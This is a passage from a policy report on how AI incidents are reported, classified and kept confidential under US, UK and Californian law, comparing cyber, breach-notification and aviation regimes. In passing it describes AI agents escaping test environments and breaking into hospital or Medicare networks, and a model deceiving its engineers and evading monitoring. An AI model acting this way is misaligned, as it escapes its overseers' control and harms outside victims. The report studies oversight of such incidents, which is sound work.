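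- **Intelligence support** means explaining the wider threat. The office of the Director of National Intelligence brings together what the intelligence agencies know about the attackers and their aims.

If ransomware shut down a hospital's computers, CISA could help restore them while the FBI traced the ransom payment and intelligence analysts looked for links to a foreign government. The hospital would not have to choose among them, because the directive requires whichever agency hears first to notify the others. For a significant incident, the agencies form a joint group to coordinate their work.

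This arrangement would suit AI incidents better than a rule that assigns each case to one agency. In the earlier jailbreak example, the fraud victims need help, the police need to find the fraudster, and the developer needs to close the gap in its safeguards. All of this can begin before anyone decides whether the case is a consumer or security matter.

The three functions would still leave gaps. A control incident has no attacker to pursue, so someone has to investigate the model instead, and PPD-41 does not assign that job to anyone. The directive also does not assign any agency to get compensation for people who were harmed. In the hospital's case, the patients whose records were stolen would depend on separate health privacy rules.

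### Why legal protection did not guarantee sharing

Before CIRCIA, Congress tried to get companies to share more information by protecting those that volunteered it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits and public records requests when they share technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a hostile server. DHS built a free service, Automated Indicator Sharing, to pass these signs between the government and companies within minutes.

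The DHS inspector general has audited the service several times. An audit published in 2020 found that more organizations had joined, but DHS had made little progress in improving the quality of the information. Many participants took information without contributing any, and some said what they received lacked the context they needed to act on it.

In 2024 the inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that participation was at its lowest since 2017. A major contributor within the government had stopped sharing because of security concerns, and CISA had no strategy for recruiting or keeping contributors. A later audit found that the volume had recovered to more than 10 million indicators in 2024, from about 1 million the year before, but that a few partners accounted for much of the growth.

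The legal protections were the same throughout, so they can't explain the fall or the recovery. They may have been necessary, since some companies would presumably have refused to share without them, but they were clearly not sufficient. Volume is also a poor measure of success, because a million hostile addresses may be less useful than one good description of how an attacker got in. The audits suggest that an AI reporting system would need recipients who send back something useful, and that it shouldn't depend on a few large contributors. Avoiding that dependence will be hard when only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models.

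### What breach notification achieved

State breach notification laws work differently, because they require companies to warn the people whose data was stolen. The laws might also make companies more careful, since announcing a breach is embarrassing and expensive.

States adopted these laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. In a 2011 study, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti made this comparison using changes in the number of identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

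A reduction of 6.1% is modest, but the laws cost little compared with the damage a large breach can do. The estimate is uncertain because many victims never file a complaint and few know how the thief got their details. Publicity about breaches might also have led more people to complain, which would hide some of the benefit. The study doesn't show whether the improvement came from more careful companies or better-informed customers.

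Even so, this is some of the best evidence that any kind of incident notice reduces harm, and it comes from the consumer side. There are only forecasts of CIRCIA's benefits. CISA expects earlier warnings, quicker repairs and more arrests, but it did not estimate in its proposal how many attacks the reports would prevent.

Breach notices probably help most when the recipient can act on them, as Services Australia could. It is less clear what a former chatbot user could do with a letter saying an earlier version of the chatbot encouraged delusions in some people, though the letter might prompt the user or a relative to seek help.

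### When the reporter is not the victim

CIRCIA requires the organization that "experiences" an incident to report it, and the EU's NIS2 Directive likewise puts the duty on the organization that was attacked. A factory that reports ransomware has lost money and may be struggling to reopen. If reporting also exposed it to fines and lawsuits, it would have a strong reason to stay silent, and the next factory would get no warning.

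In a control incident, by contrast, the developer or operator of the AI agent reports what its own system did, and the victim is someone else. A large developer would probably be a covered entity under CIRCIA because it belongs to the information technology sector, but it would have to report only attacks that it suffered. If its agent broke into a covered hospital's network, the hospital would have to report the break-in, but it might not know about it or might blame criminals.

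If Congress copied CIRCIA's protections unchanged into an AI law, the hospital could be worse off. The developer would report to a federal agency, and the hospital could not obtain the report through a public records request or use it in court. A consumer or privacy regulator that learned of the incident solely from the report could not use it to penalize the developer. When the agency warned other organizations, it would conceal the developer's name, under a rule that protects the victim in cyber law but here would protect the company whose agent had caused the damage.

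The hospital might still be able to sue despite this protection. CIRCIA leaves ordinary records open to the courts, so the hospital could demand the agent's logs if it knew it had a reason to sue. The greatest danger is therefore that it never finds out, because CIRCIA contains no duty to notify an outside victim. Such a duty is rarely necessary under CIRCIA, since the victim normally makes the report, but an AI law that protected reports would need to add one.

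The contrast between the two kinds of reporter is not absolute. A company that loses its customers' data to hackers is a victim, but it may also have harmed those customers by ignoring an obvious flaw. CIRCIA's protections already make it a little harder to hold such a company to account, and the breach notification laws partly make up for this by requiring the company to tell its customers. An AI developer, in turn, is not always at fault when an agent does something nobody could reasonably have predicted.

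Without legal protection, a developer that feared a lawsuit might write only a brief root-cause analysis, or none. The case for protection is strongest for near-misses. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and fails, nobody outside the company has been harmed, so a confidential report takes no evidence away from a victim, and it could help other developers avoid the same mistake. Once an agent has entered someone else's system, there is a victim who may need evidence. The law could still keep the developer's analysis out of court, as CIRCIA does, but only if the developer had promptly told the victim what happened and preserved the logs. A developer that stayed silent for a month would lose the protection, which would give developers a reason to warn victims early.

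## What is lost when a report is classified or kept confidential?

Legal protection makes companies more willing to report, but it means fewer people can read their reports. How much is lost depends on the kind of restriction and on who needed the information.

### Four kinds of restriction

| Restriction | Who imposes it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government classification | An official with classification authority | People with clearances who receive the information | The government declassifies it |
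| Statutory confidentiality | A legislature | Mainly the agency that holds the report | An exception in the law, or often the company's consent |
| Traffic Light Protocol | The sender | Recipients, by convention | The sender changes the label |
| Trade secret redaction | Usually the company | Anyone who receives only the redacted copy | The secret becomes public, or an agency or court rejects the claim |

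Classification is the strictest of the four. A reader must have both a security clearance and a need to know, and leaking the contents can be a crime. Statutory confidentiality, such as CIRCIA's exemption from public records laws, mainly restrains the agency, so the company that wrote the report can usually publish the same facts at any time.

FIRST, the association of incident response teams, maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely information may be shared. RED limits information to the people in the exchange, AMBER+STRICT to their organization, AMBER to their organization and its clients, and GREEN to a wider professional community. CLEAR, the label on the US guidance on AI agents, sets no limit. The labels have no legal force of their own and do not override public records laws, but a recipient who ignores one may stop receiving warnings. An IT firm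 that follows an AMBER+STRICT label can use the warning to protect its own systems but cannot pass it on to the hospitals it serves.

Trade secret redaction removes passages and leaves the rest of the document readable. The company normally chooses which passages to remove, so it may remove more than it needs to, and readers have little way to check.

### When can a private company's information be classified?

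A US official cannot classify a company's document merely because publishing it would be dangerous. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows classification only if the government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had it produced. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as intelligence methods or weaknesses in systems that matter to national security. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do.

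OpenAI's logs of the Medicare break-in would not normally meet the first of those conditions. If the company sent a copy to the NSA, the agency could classify its analysis of the logs, especially if it added intelligence about foreign hackers, but OpenAI could generally still publish the originals. A company that tests a model under a classified contract has much less freedom to publish its results, because it produces them for the government.

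Two older laws go further. The Atomic Energy Act restricts certain information about nuclear weapons no matter who created it, so a developer whose model produced a warhead design might not be free to describe the output. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government forbid publication of a private inventor's patent application.

Informal pressure may matter more than either law. A developer that wants the White House's goodwill for its next release may well stay quiet if an official asks it to, and no court would review that request.

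### Victims, users and other developers

The victim of an intrusion needs to know that it happened, what the intruder reached and how to fix the flaw. If the developer tells only a security agency and the agency classifies its findings, the victim may leave the flaw open for others to use. The victim may also not learn that it has a legal claim until the time limit for suing has passed or the developer has deleted the logs.

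Users need to know only which product is dangerous, how, and what to do about it. Little of this is sensitive in an ordinary consumer case. A parent deciding whether to let a child use a companion chatbot needs to know that other children have been harmed, but does not need the wording that defeats the chatbot's safeguards.

Other developers need to know an incident's technical cause, which is often the most sensitive part of the report. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can exchange some of this information. But a small company outside the Forum could run the same kind of test with the same weakness and learn of the danger only when its own agent escaped.

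### Regulators and courts

A consumer regulator that can see secret evidence may still be unable to use it. Before the road-safety regulator NHTSA can order a recall over a manufacturer's objections, federal law requires it to give the manufacturer the information behind its initial decision, publish a notice, and let interested people respond. It cannot take these steps with classified evidence.

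Suppose an intelligence agency intercepted a message showing that hackers could make one brand of robotaxi ignore red lights. If the message stayed classified, NHTSA would have to reproduce the fault in its own tests, or persuade the manufacturer to act without saying how it knew. The manufacturer might agree, since manufacturers start most recalls themselves. But if it refused, passengers would keep riding in the cars while NHTSA looked for evidence it could disclose.

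Many consumer protection officials, especially at the state level, have no security clearance and would not know to ask about a classified report. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, might hear of a classified incident through the Super Intelligence Force, but he could not pass the details to investigators who lack clearances.

In federal criminal cases, a statute lets judges approve an unclassified summary of secret evidence. Civil cases have no equivalent statute, and the government can ask the judge to exclude the evidence altogether as a state secret.

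The leading precedent concerned an accident report. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its report on the crash, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the document. The widows settled for less than the trial court had awarded them. The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s. It described an engine fire and neglected maintenance, and contained little about the equipment. In 2005 an appeals court declined to reopen the case because it did not find that the Air Force had deceived the courts.

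An AI case could go the same way if an agent injured someone while working for a defense agency. A family suing over an ordinary chatbot is much less likely to face a state secrets claim. The defendant would more probably claim commercial confidentiality, in which case a judge can let the family's lawyers read the documents but not publish them.

### Researchers and voters

Researchers need many comparable incident records covering several years. Hoefer points out that evaluators could use such records to design tests, standards bodies to learn which precautions work, and insurers to judge which controls reduce risk. Companies voluntarily supply few such records. CalMatters, a California news organization, cites a Stanford University group that found only three of 13 AI companies regularly producing incident reports. Researchers have also lost an official source, because the US government's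 center for testing advanced AI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

Voters need to judge how their own government handled an incident, as well as how the company did. In the Medicare case, the prime minister's announcement revealed the breach, but only the emails tabled in parliament showed how long OpenAI's warning had gone unread. If officials had classified those emails, Australians could have blamed OpenAI for its delay without learning that their government had also been slow.

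### What California will publish under SB 53

Several of these restrictions can apply to a single report under SB 53. The state's web page on the law, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directs developers and the public to a confidential online portal. The page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, so security staff may well be the first to read the reports.

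If an unreleased model deceives its developer's engineers and evades their monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe, the company files a short report. Nobody can obtain that report under California's public records law. According to the text on CounselStack, the exemption also covers incident reports from the public and concerns that employees raise under the law's whistleblower provisions. If an engineer's account contradicted the company's, the public could not obtain either one through a records request.

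CalMatters reports that the governor and legislators will see incident reports, possibly without details that companies call trade secrets. But the statute makes forwarding a report optional.

Everyone else must rely on an annual report, which the Office will produce from January 1, 2027. The information in it will be anonymized and combined, so readers will not learn which models were involved. It must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report will cover only incidents the Office has reviewed, and because the Office doesn't have to review reports from the public, some of those may never be counted.

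Combining cases works well when there are many of them, but SB 53's threshold is so high that the Office may receive only a few reports a year, or none. The Office will therefore have difficulty making its report both anonymous and informative. A statement that two incidents occurred would be of almost no use to a hospital choosing an AI model, while a fuller description could identify the developer, since there are only a handful.

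Access is even tighter for summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. The California State Assembly's analysis lists this restriction among the bill's amendments, which removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements.

SB 53 does make some other information public. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks. A developer that redacts a required document must describe and justify the cuts as far as it safely can, and must keep the original text for five years. The exemption from public records law doesn't stop a company from publishing its own account of an incident, as Anthropic did in October. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, other than reasonable ones made in good faith, so a developer that denied a known incident could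 be fined, though it could still choose to say nothing publicly.

### How often do agencies classify too much?

Officials have a personal reason to classify when in doubt, because leaking a secret can end a career, while marking an ordinary document secret rarely has consequences. But the 2009 order prohibits classifying information when there is significant doubt about the need to. It also forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to prevent embarrassment.

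Official reviews have found a gap between the rules and the practice, but they differ on its size:

- In 2004, the commission on the September 11 attacks concluded that security rules encouraged over-classification. It also thought that publicity about the August 2001 arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, an extremist taking flight lessons, might have derailed the plot.
- In 2006, the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, examined 1,353 records that agencies had withdrawn from the open shelves of the National Archives. It found that 24% clearly should not have been classified and that another 12% were questionable.
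- The panel that hears appeals against classification released more text from about three quarters of the documents it decided in its first two decades.
- In 2013, the Justice Department's inspector general found no widespread misclassification in a sample of the department's recent documents, though some carried the wrong markings or contained information that should not have been classified.

The highest figure probably overstates the error rate for new documents, because it comes from documents whose classification someone chose to appeal, many of them decades old. None of the reviews covered AI incidents. They make it likely that a security agency would classify some details of AI incidents needlessly, but they cannot show how many.

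Unclassified information has a similar problem. In 2009, a presidential task force counted more than 100 markings that federal agencies used for information they considered sensitive but not classified.

### The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board

For three years, the United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board, whose job included turning restricted facts about cyberattacks into public lessons. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021, with members from government and industry, and loosely modeled it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes.

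The Cyber Safety Review Board's most important review concerned Chinese hackers who broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023 and stole tens of thousands of messages from senior US officials' accounts. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes how the board uncovered serious undisclosed errors, found the intrusion preventable and criticized Microsoft's security culture. Microsoft's chief executive then told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Greene helped create the board and later served on it, so he is not a neutral judge, but the board's public report supports his account. The report also revealed that Microsoft had published a mistaken explanation of the break-in and knowingly left it uncorrected for months, which customers could not have discovered themselves.

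The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in January 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the department's memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". One of the committees, the Cyber Safety Review Board, was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had entered the networks of at least nine US telecommunications companies. In The Record's *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board*, four Democratic senators complain that the dismissal deprived the public of a fuller account of those attacks.

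Some of the loss is hard to reverse. The board had taken a few years to work out how to investigate, and a former member told Axios that new members would probably have to restart the Salt Typhoon review (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). Almost two years later, the board still had no new members. Hanson (2026) reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that after a series of large computer failures in November, the affected organizations were mostly left to investigate themselves.

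The old board completed only three reviews, could not force anyone to cooperate and could not choose its own cases. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, objected that it had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. The board might also have had no role in the AI break-ins of 2026, because its charter required probable harm to national security, the economy or public confidence. METR published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but only because OpenAI allowed it.

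Two bills would create a successor that covers AI as well as cyber incidents. The bipartisan ROOT CAUSE Act would put the new board inside CISA, while Senator Ed Markey's bill would make it independent and let it issue subpoenas. If either bill does not pass by January 3, Congress would have to start again on it.

### The case for secrecy

A detailed report on an unrepaired flaw can show readers how to exploit it. F5 had a good reason to delay announcing the theft of its source code until customers could install a fix. The danger may last longer with AI, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards sometimes works on others, and developers cannot always remove the weakness as cleanly as they can fix a software bug.

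Publicity can also spoil an investigation by prompting a suspect to destroy evidence or change methods. Greene would have a review board wait until an intrusion ends before starting work, because its questions would distract the people trying to remove the intruder.

Some direct evidence supports the argument about candor. During the response to Salt Typhoon in late 2024, companies feared that CISA would pass what they told it to the review board. Greene, who was working at CISA by then, spent a lot of time assuring them that it would not. He was astonished that they were more comfortable giving embarrassing information to criminal investigators and intelligence agencies than to an agency whose only mission is defense.

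This is one official's recollection, but it suggests that companies may fear a critical public report more than a criminal investigator. If so, a regulator that publishes what it receives could lead AI developers to use the security channel instead. Greene thinks the board's close association with CISA was perhaps the biggest mistake in its design, and the ROOT CAUSE Act could repeat it.

### How aviation protects candor and still publishes

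In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, partly in response to that crash. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to voluntarily report close calls and mistakes. NASA runs the system because many pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licenses. NASA's staff remove identifying details, send out alerts and add reports to a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes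 or accidents.

The rules for aviation accidents are nearly the opposite of those for confidential reports. The NTSB names the airline and the aircraft, publishes most of its evidence and states the probable cause. Candor still has limited protection. Nobody may use the board's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, although investigators' factual findings are usually admissible. The board also publishes only a transcript of the relevant parts of a cockpit conversation, never the recording.

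An AI incident reporting system built on this model would keep near-misses confidential and publish an account once an agent had harmed someone outside the company. But anonymity would be much harder to maintain than in aviation, where a report could come from any of many thousands of pilots. A description of hundreds of agents cooperating on a hacking test would have pointed to one of very few developers.

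A pilot who reports a near-miss mostly needs protection from the regulator, whereas an engineer who reported one at an AI company would need protection from their employer, because the report would contain the company's secrets.

### A public warning without details

In December 2026, US agencies tried to warn the public about a danger while keeping the technical facts secret. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but did not identify the affected systems. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", yet the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

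Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack related to post-quantum cryptography, and it was unclear whether the agencies were referring to that research. On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they were not. His agency had learned of the new discovery through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

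In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the Financial Times had reported this two days earlier. The discovery was probably not an AI incident, since it is not known to have harmed anyone and the companies were deliberately testing what their models could do. But it raised the same problem of how to warn people about something too dangerous to describe.

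Without public details, people speculated about the consequences. Some people online feared that banks and much of the internet would become vulnerable within days or weeks (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies fell sharply and cybersecurity stocks rose sharply. One US official said that people did not have to hoard food.

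Withholding the mathematics was still reasonable, because everyone had the same remedy, moving to the new standards, and nobody needed to understand the flaw to begin. Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), but the attacks it described then did not affect any system in use.

The secrecy still caused problems beyond the panic. A bank that uses several kinds of encryption cannot tell which of its systems to replace first. Outside cryptographers cannot check the assurance that there is no immediate threat. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but will not publish exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot measure the delay.

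The December 5 statement disclosed who had found the weaknesses, that the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's published papers, and that the new standards did not have them. The agencies could have avoided some of the confusion by including these facts in the first warning, and none of them would have shown an attacker how to break anything.

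## Are AI incidents being treated too much as security matters?

Few people objected to keeping the mathematics of the cryptographic weaknesses secret. Critics complain more broadly that governments have come to treat AI problems in general as national security threats, including many that ordinary regulators could handle. Political scientists call this process securitization, and their theory helps clarify the complaint.

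### The theory and a test

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* that an issue, however dangerous, becomes a security matter only when someone presents it as a threat to survival and others accept that claim. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of road accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorism does. Governments deal with road accidents through ordinary politics, but since 2001 they have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and wars.

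The White House's October 9 demand that AI companies report incidents shows how the theory's four main elements might apply to AI.

| Element | Meaning | In the October demand |
|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | Whoever declares the threat, usually someone with authority | The Super Intelligence Force |
| Referent object | The thing under threat, which has a claim to survive | National security |
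| Audience | Those who must accept the claim | AI companies, Congress and the public |
| Exceptional measure | A step outside the normal rules | A reporting duty with no clear basis in statute |

The case fits only loosely. Twenty unprocessed visa applications did not threaten the survival of the United States, and the Force spoke of a national security obligation, which is a weaker claim. The measure is exceptional mainly in its legal basis, since the road-safety regulator has required crash reports from car companies for years. Congress, an important part of the audience, has not turned the demand into law.

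Later scholars added that securitization can happen through routine administration, without any dramatic speech. That account fits AI incidents better, since a report can become a security matter simply because only a security agency checks its inbox at night.

Securitization theory doesn't determine whether a threat is real. Its founders generally saw security as "a failure to deal with issues of normal politics", in the words of E-International Relations, but some critics reply that a problem as grave as climate change deserves emergency treatment. A reasonable test for over-securitization is whether a security body takes over an incident, or restricts what others can learn about it, when an ordinary regulator could have dealt with the harm at least as well. By this test, telling the Australian Signals Directorate about the Medicare break-in is clearly not over-securitization, but hiding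 a series of chatbot-related deaths from parents because the case files also contain a jailbreak would be.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the new name better reflected what the team had always worked on, according to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the work did not center on free speech or deciding what counts as bias.

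"Always" was an exaggeration, because at the institute's launch in November 2023 the government had said it would explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control over AI. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the change a significant departure from that mandate. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, citing Politico, reports a smaller sign of the change on the institute's website, which had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" as a reason for evaluating models.

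The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office, and closer ties to the defense ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. Fraud, the most obvious consumer harm on the list, remained in its remit. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the risk of losing control of AI did too. Other parts of the technology department continued to handle bias.

The renaming changed less for incident reports than people arguing about it suggest. The institute does research and has never handled complaints, so someone rejected by biased hiring software could not have taken the case there before 2025 either.

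### The American center and the NSA

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the fall of 2026, after the administration adopted its new term for AI. Most of its work concerns security, though neither new name contains the word. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, studies of adversaries' AI systems, and searches for backdoors in them. The list doesn't include bias, fraud or harm to consumers.

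The institute set up a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks before it dropped "safety" from its name, and NIST reports that more than ten agencies had joined by May 2026. That month, new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provided for tests in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

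An AI body can drop the word "safety" from its name without moving toward security. NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a separate group, became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026, and The National (2026) reports that its new goals are innovation and adoption. A critic could fairly object to that change too, but not on the grounds that it treats AI as a security matter.

An executive order of June 2, 2026 probably mattered more than any of the new names. It created classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). NIST, CAISI's parent, is only a consultant on the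 design of the tests and the arrangement, as Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should evaluate the models.

A week later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (relayed in Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Objections also came from the administration's own party. Republican Senator Ted Budd sent a letter asking the White House to let the center publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He also pointed out that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

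NIST still lists new material from the center, including the guidance on control incidents, a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, and an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. The Associated Press therefore overstated things slightly when it wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. Reports on the leading American models do seem to be missing, which would mean Americans can learn more from their government about Chinese models than about the ones most of them use.

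The NSA's AI Security Center, founded in 2023, is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. It still mainly protects AI in national security systems and at defense contractors. A presidential memorandum in June added work with willing AI companies, which Horizon says could include joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff, and stronger data center security. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines its subject as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Read literally, that could cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm. But the rest of the definition is about attacks, theft and damage, and there is no sign that the center takes cases involving self-harm.

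The NSA also uses these models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One cites a *New York Times* report that the agency was testing whether a version of Anthropic's Mythos could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Unlike a consumer regulator, the NSA could have mixed motives if it learned that an AI agent had found a new way into a common product. It would want American systems repaired, but it might also want to use the method abroad.

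### A channel to Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel made a rival government a new kind of recipient for incident reports. When the two presidents met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Neither side appears to have published a definition of a reportable incident.

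The channel could make some incidents less of a security matter. Critical Legal Thinking describes the security dilemma, in which one state cannot tell whether another's actions are defensive or offensive, so it prepares for the worst. An AI agent that broke into a Chinese ministry's server without instructions would look much like an American spy operation. A quick message saying a company had lost control of a test might prevent retaliation, if Beijing believed it. A 1971 agreement provides a precedent: it requires Washington and Moscow to tell each other at once about an accident that could detonate a nuclear weapon.

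Language may be an obstacle. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts and shows that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and that it occurs most distinctively alongside "stability". Chinese officials might therefore think the channel should cover a chatbot that spreads forbidden political content, while American officials would expect to hear about runaway agents.

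### What the incident records can show

If governments have treated AI too much as a security matter, one might expect most recorded incidents to fall outside the usual work of security agencies. Stanford University's AI Index reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. No full-year figure is available for 2026 yet, and the database's editors often add incidents months after they happen.

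The classification of 1,498 incidents described earlier is a useful guide to the mix of harms, though it pools several years and so cannot show a change between 2025 and 2026. Even if every case listed under "malicious actors" or "privacy and security" belonged with a security agency, 819 incidents, or 55%, would be left for other authorities. That assumption gives security agencies far too many cases, because the malicious actors include ordinary fraudsters with cloned voices.

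The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan news worldwide, group articles about the same event and sort them by type of harm. It also counts hazards, so its totals are not comparable with those of the hand-edited database. Neither catalog divides its entries into security and consumer matters, and any such split depends on the judgment of whoever makes it.

Both catalogs depend largely on press reports, so they miss incidents that journalists never hear about. A classified incident will not appear unless it leaks, and corporate incidents often stay hidden too. Matias and Zhang note that after the Hugging Face break-in became public, developers soon found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A newspaper reader in September would not have known about the visa applications.

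This undercount may make the security share look too small, but private consumer harm is also undercounted, and nobody knows which undercount is larger. A man who loses his savings to a voice-cloning scam, for example, may be too ashamed to tell anyone.

A count also doesn't measure severity, and a hundred embarrassing deepfakes do not outweigh one attack that cuts off a city's water. The records do support the critics on one narrower point, that a system built only for security threats would leave out much of the harm people already report.

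### The argument that other harms are losing out

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, criticized the shift toward security when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He told Fortune (2025) that AI causes well-established harms from bias, discrimination and invasion of privacy, and that the government seemed to be signaling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority. In a statement to UKAuthority, he called addressing national security risks "an essential duty of any government", but objected that the AI Security Institute's new scope explicitly excluded bias. He feared that no other body had a clear plan to deal with the issues it dropped.

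Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute go further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that talk of an AI arms race has let companies replace established safety engineering with vaguer standards, which speeds up military use and makes the country less secure. AI Now made a similar point about the British institute's new defense partners, warning that the models have weaknesses attackers could exploit. On this view, the security label can lower the standard of proof for a product that would fail an ordinary safety review.

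There is good evidence that official attention has moved toward security. Guo and Zhang examined policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and measured which terms appeared close together. In the American texts, the most influential terms were education, employment, finance, justice and health, which are areas that consumer and civil rights agencies usually handle. The June 2026 order is about hacking. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier texts included a broad order from President Biden, which Trump later revoked, while the June 2026 text is a single order on cybersecurity.

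The claim about staff is weaker. The Food and Drug Administration lost many of its AI scientists in 2025. But CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency, lost about a third of its workforce over roughly the same period, according to Horizon. Both losses seem to result more from general cuts than from a transfer from consumer protection to security. Any gain CAISI made from securitization was small. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports.

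Consumer authorities are also still active. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in the fall of 2026, and 42 attorneys general fought the sale of Character.AI's chats. But these actions mostly responded to harm that was already public, and they don't show that anyone is collecting early reports of harm.

The critics' case is stronger on secrecy. The White House's cyber office refused to release key documents on its voluntary testing program, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project that followed a public records lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Test questions about hacking may well need protection, but it is harder to see how releasing the rules of a voluntary program would be dangerous. If an agent escaped during one of the new classified tests,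 the government's account of the incident would probably be classified from the start, whatever the escape involved.

### The argument for involving security agencies

Defenders of the shift can point out that the best-known incidents of 2026 were break-ins. If human hackers had carried them out, few people would have objected to calling a cyber agency.

Attacks by people using AI also increased sharply. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, which is more than a sevenfold increase in the daily rate. Many of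 these breaches probably involved AI. In early December, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide.

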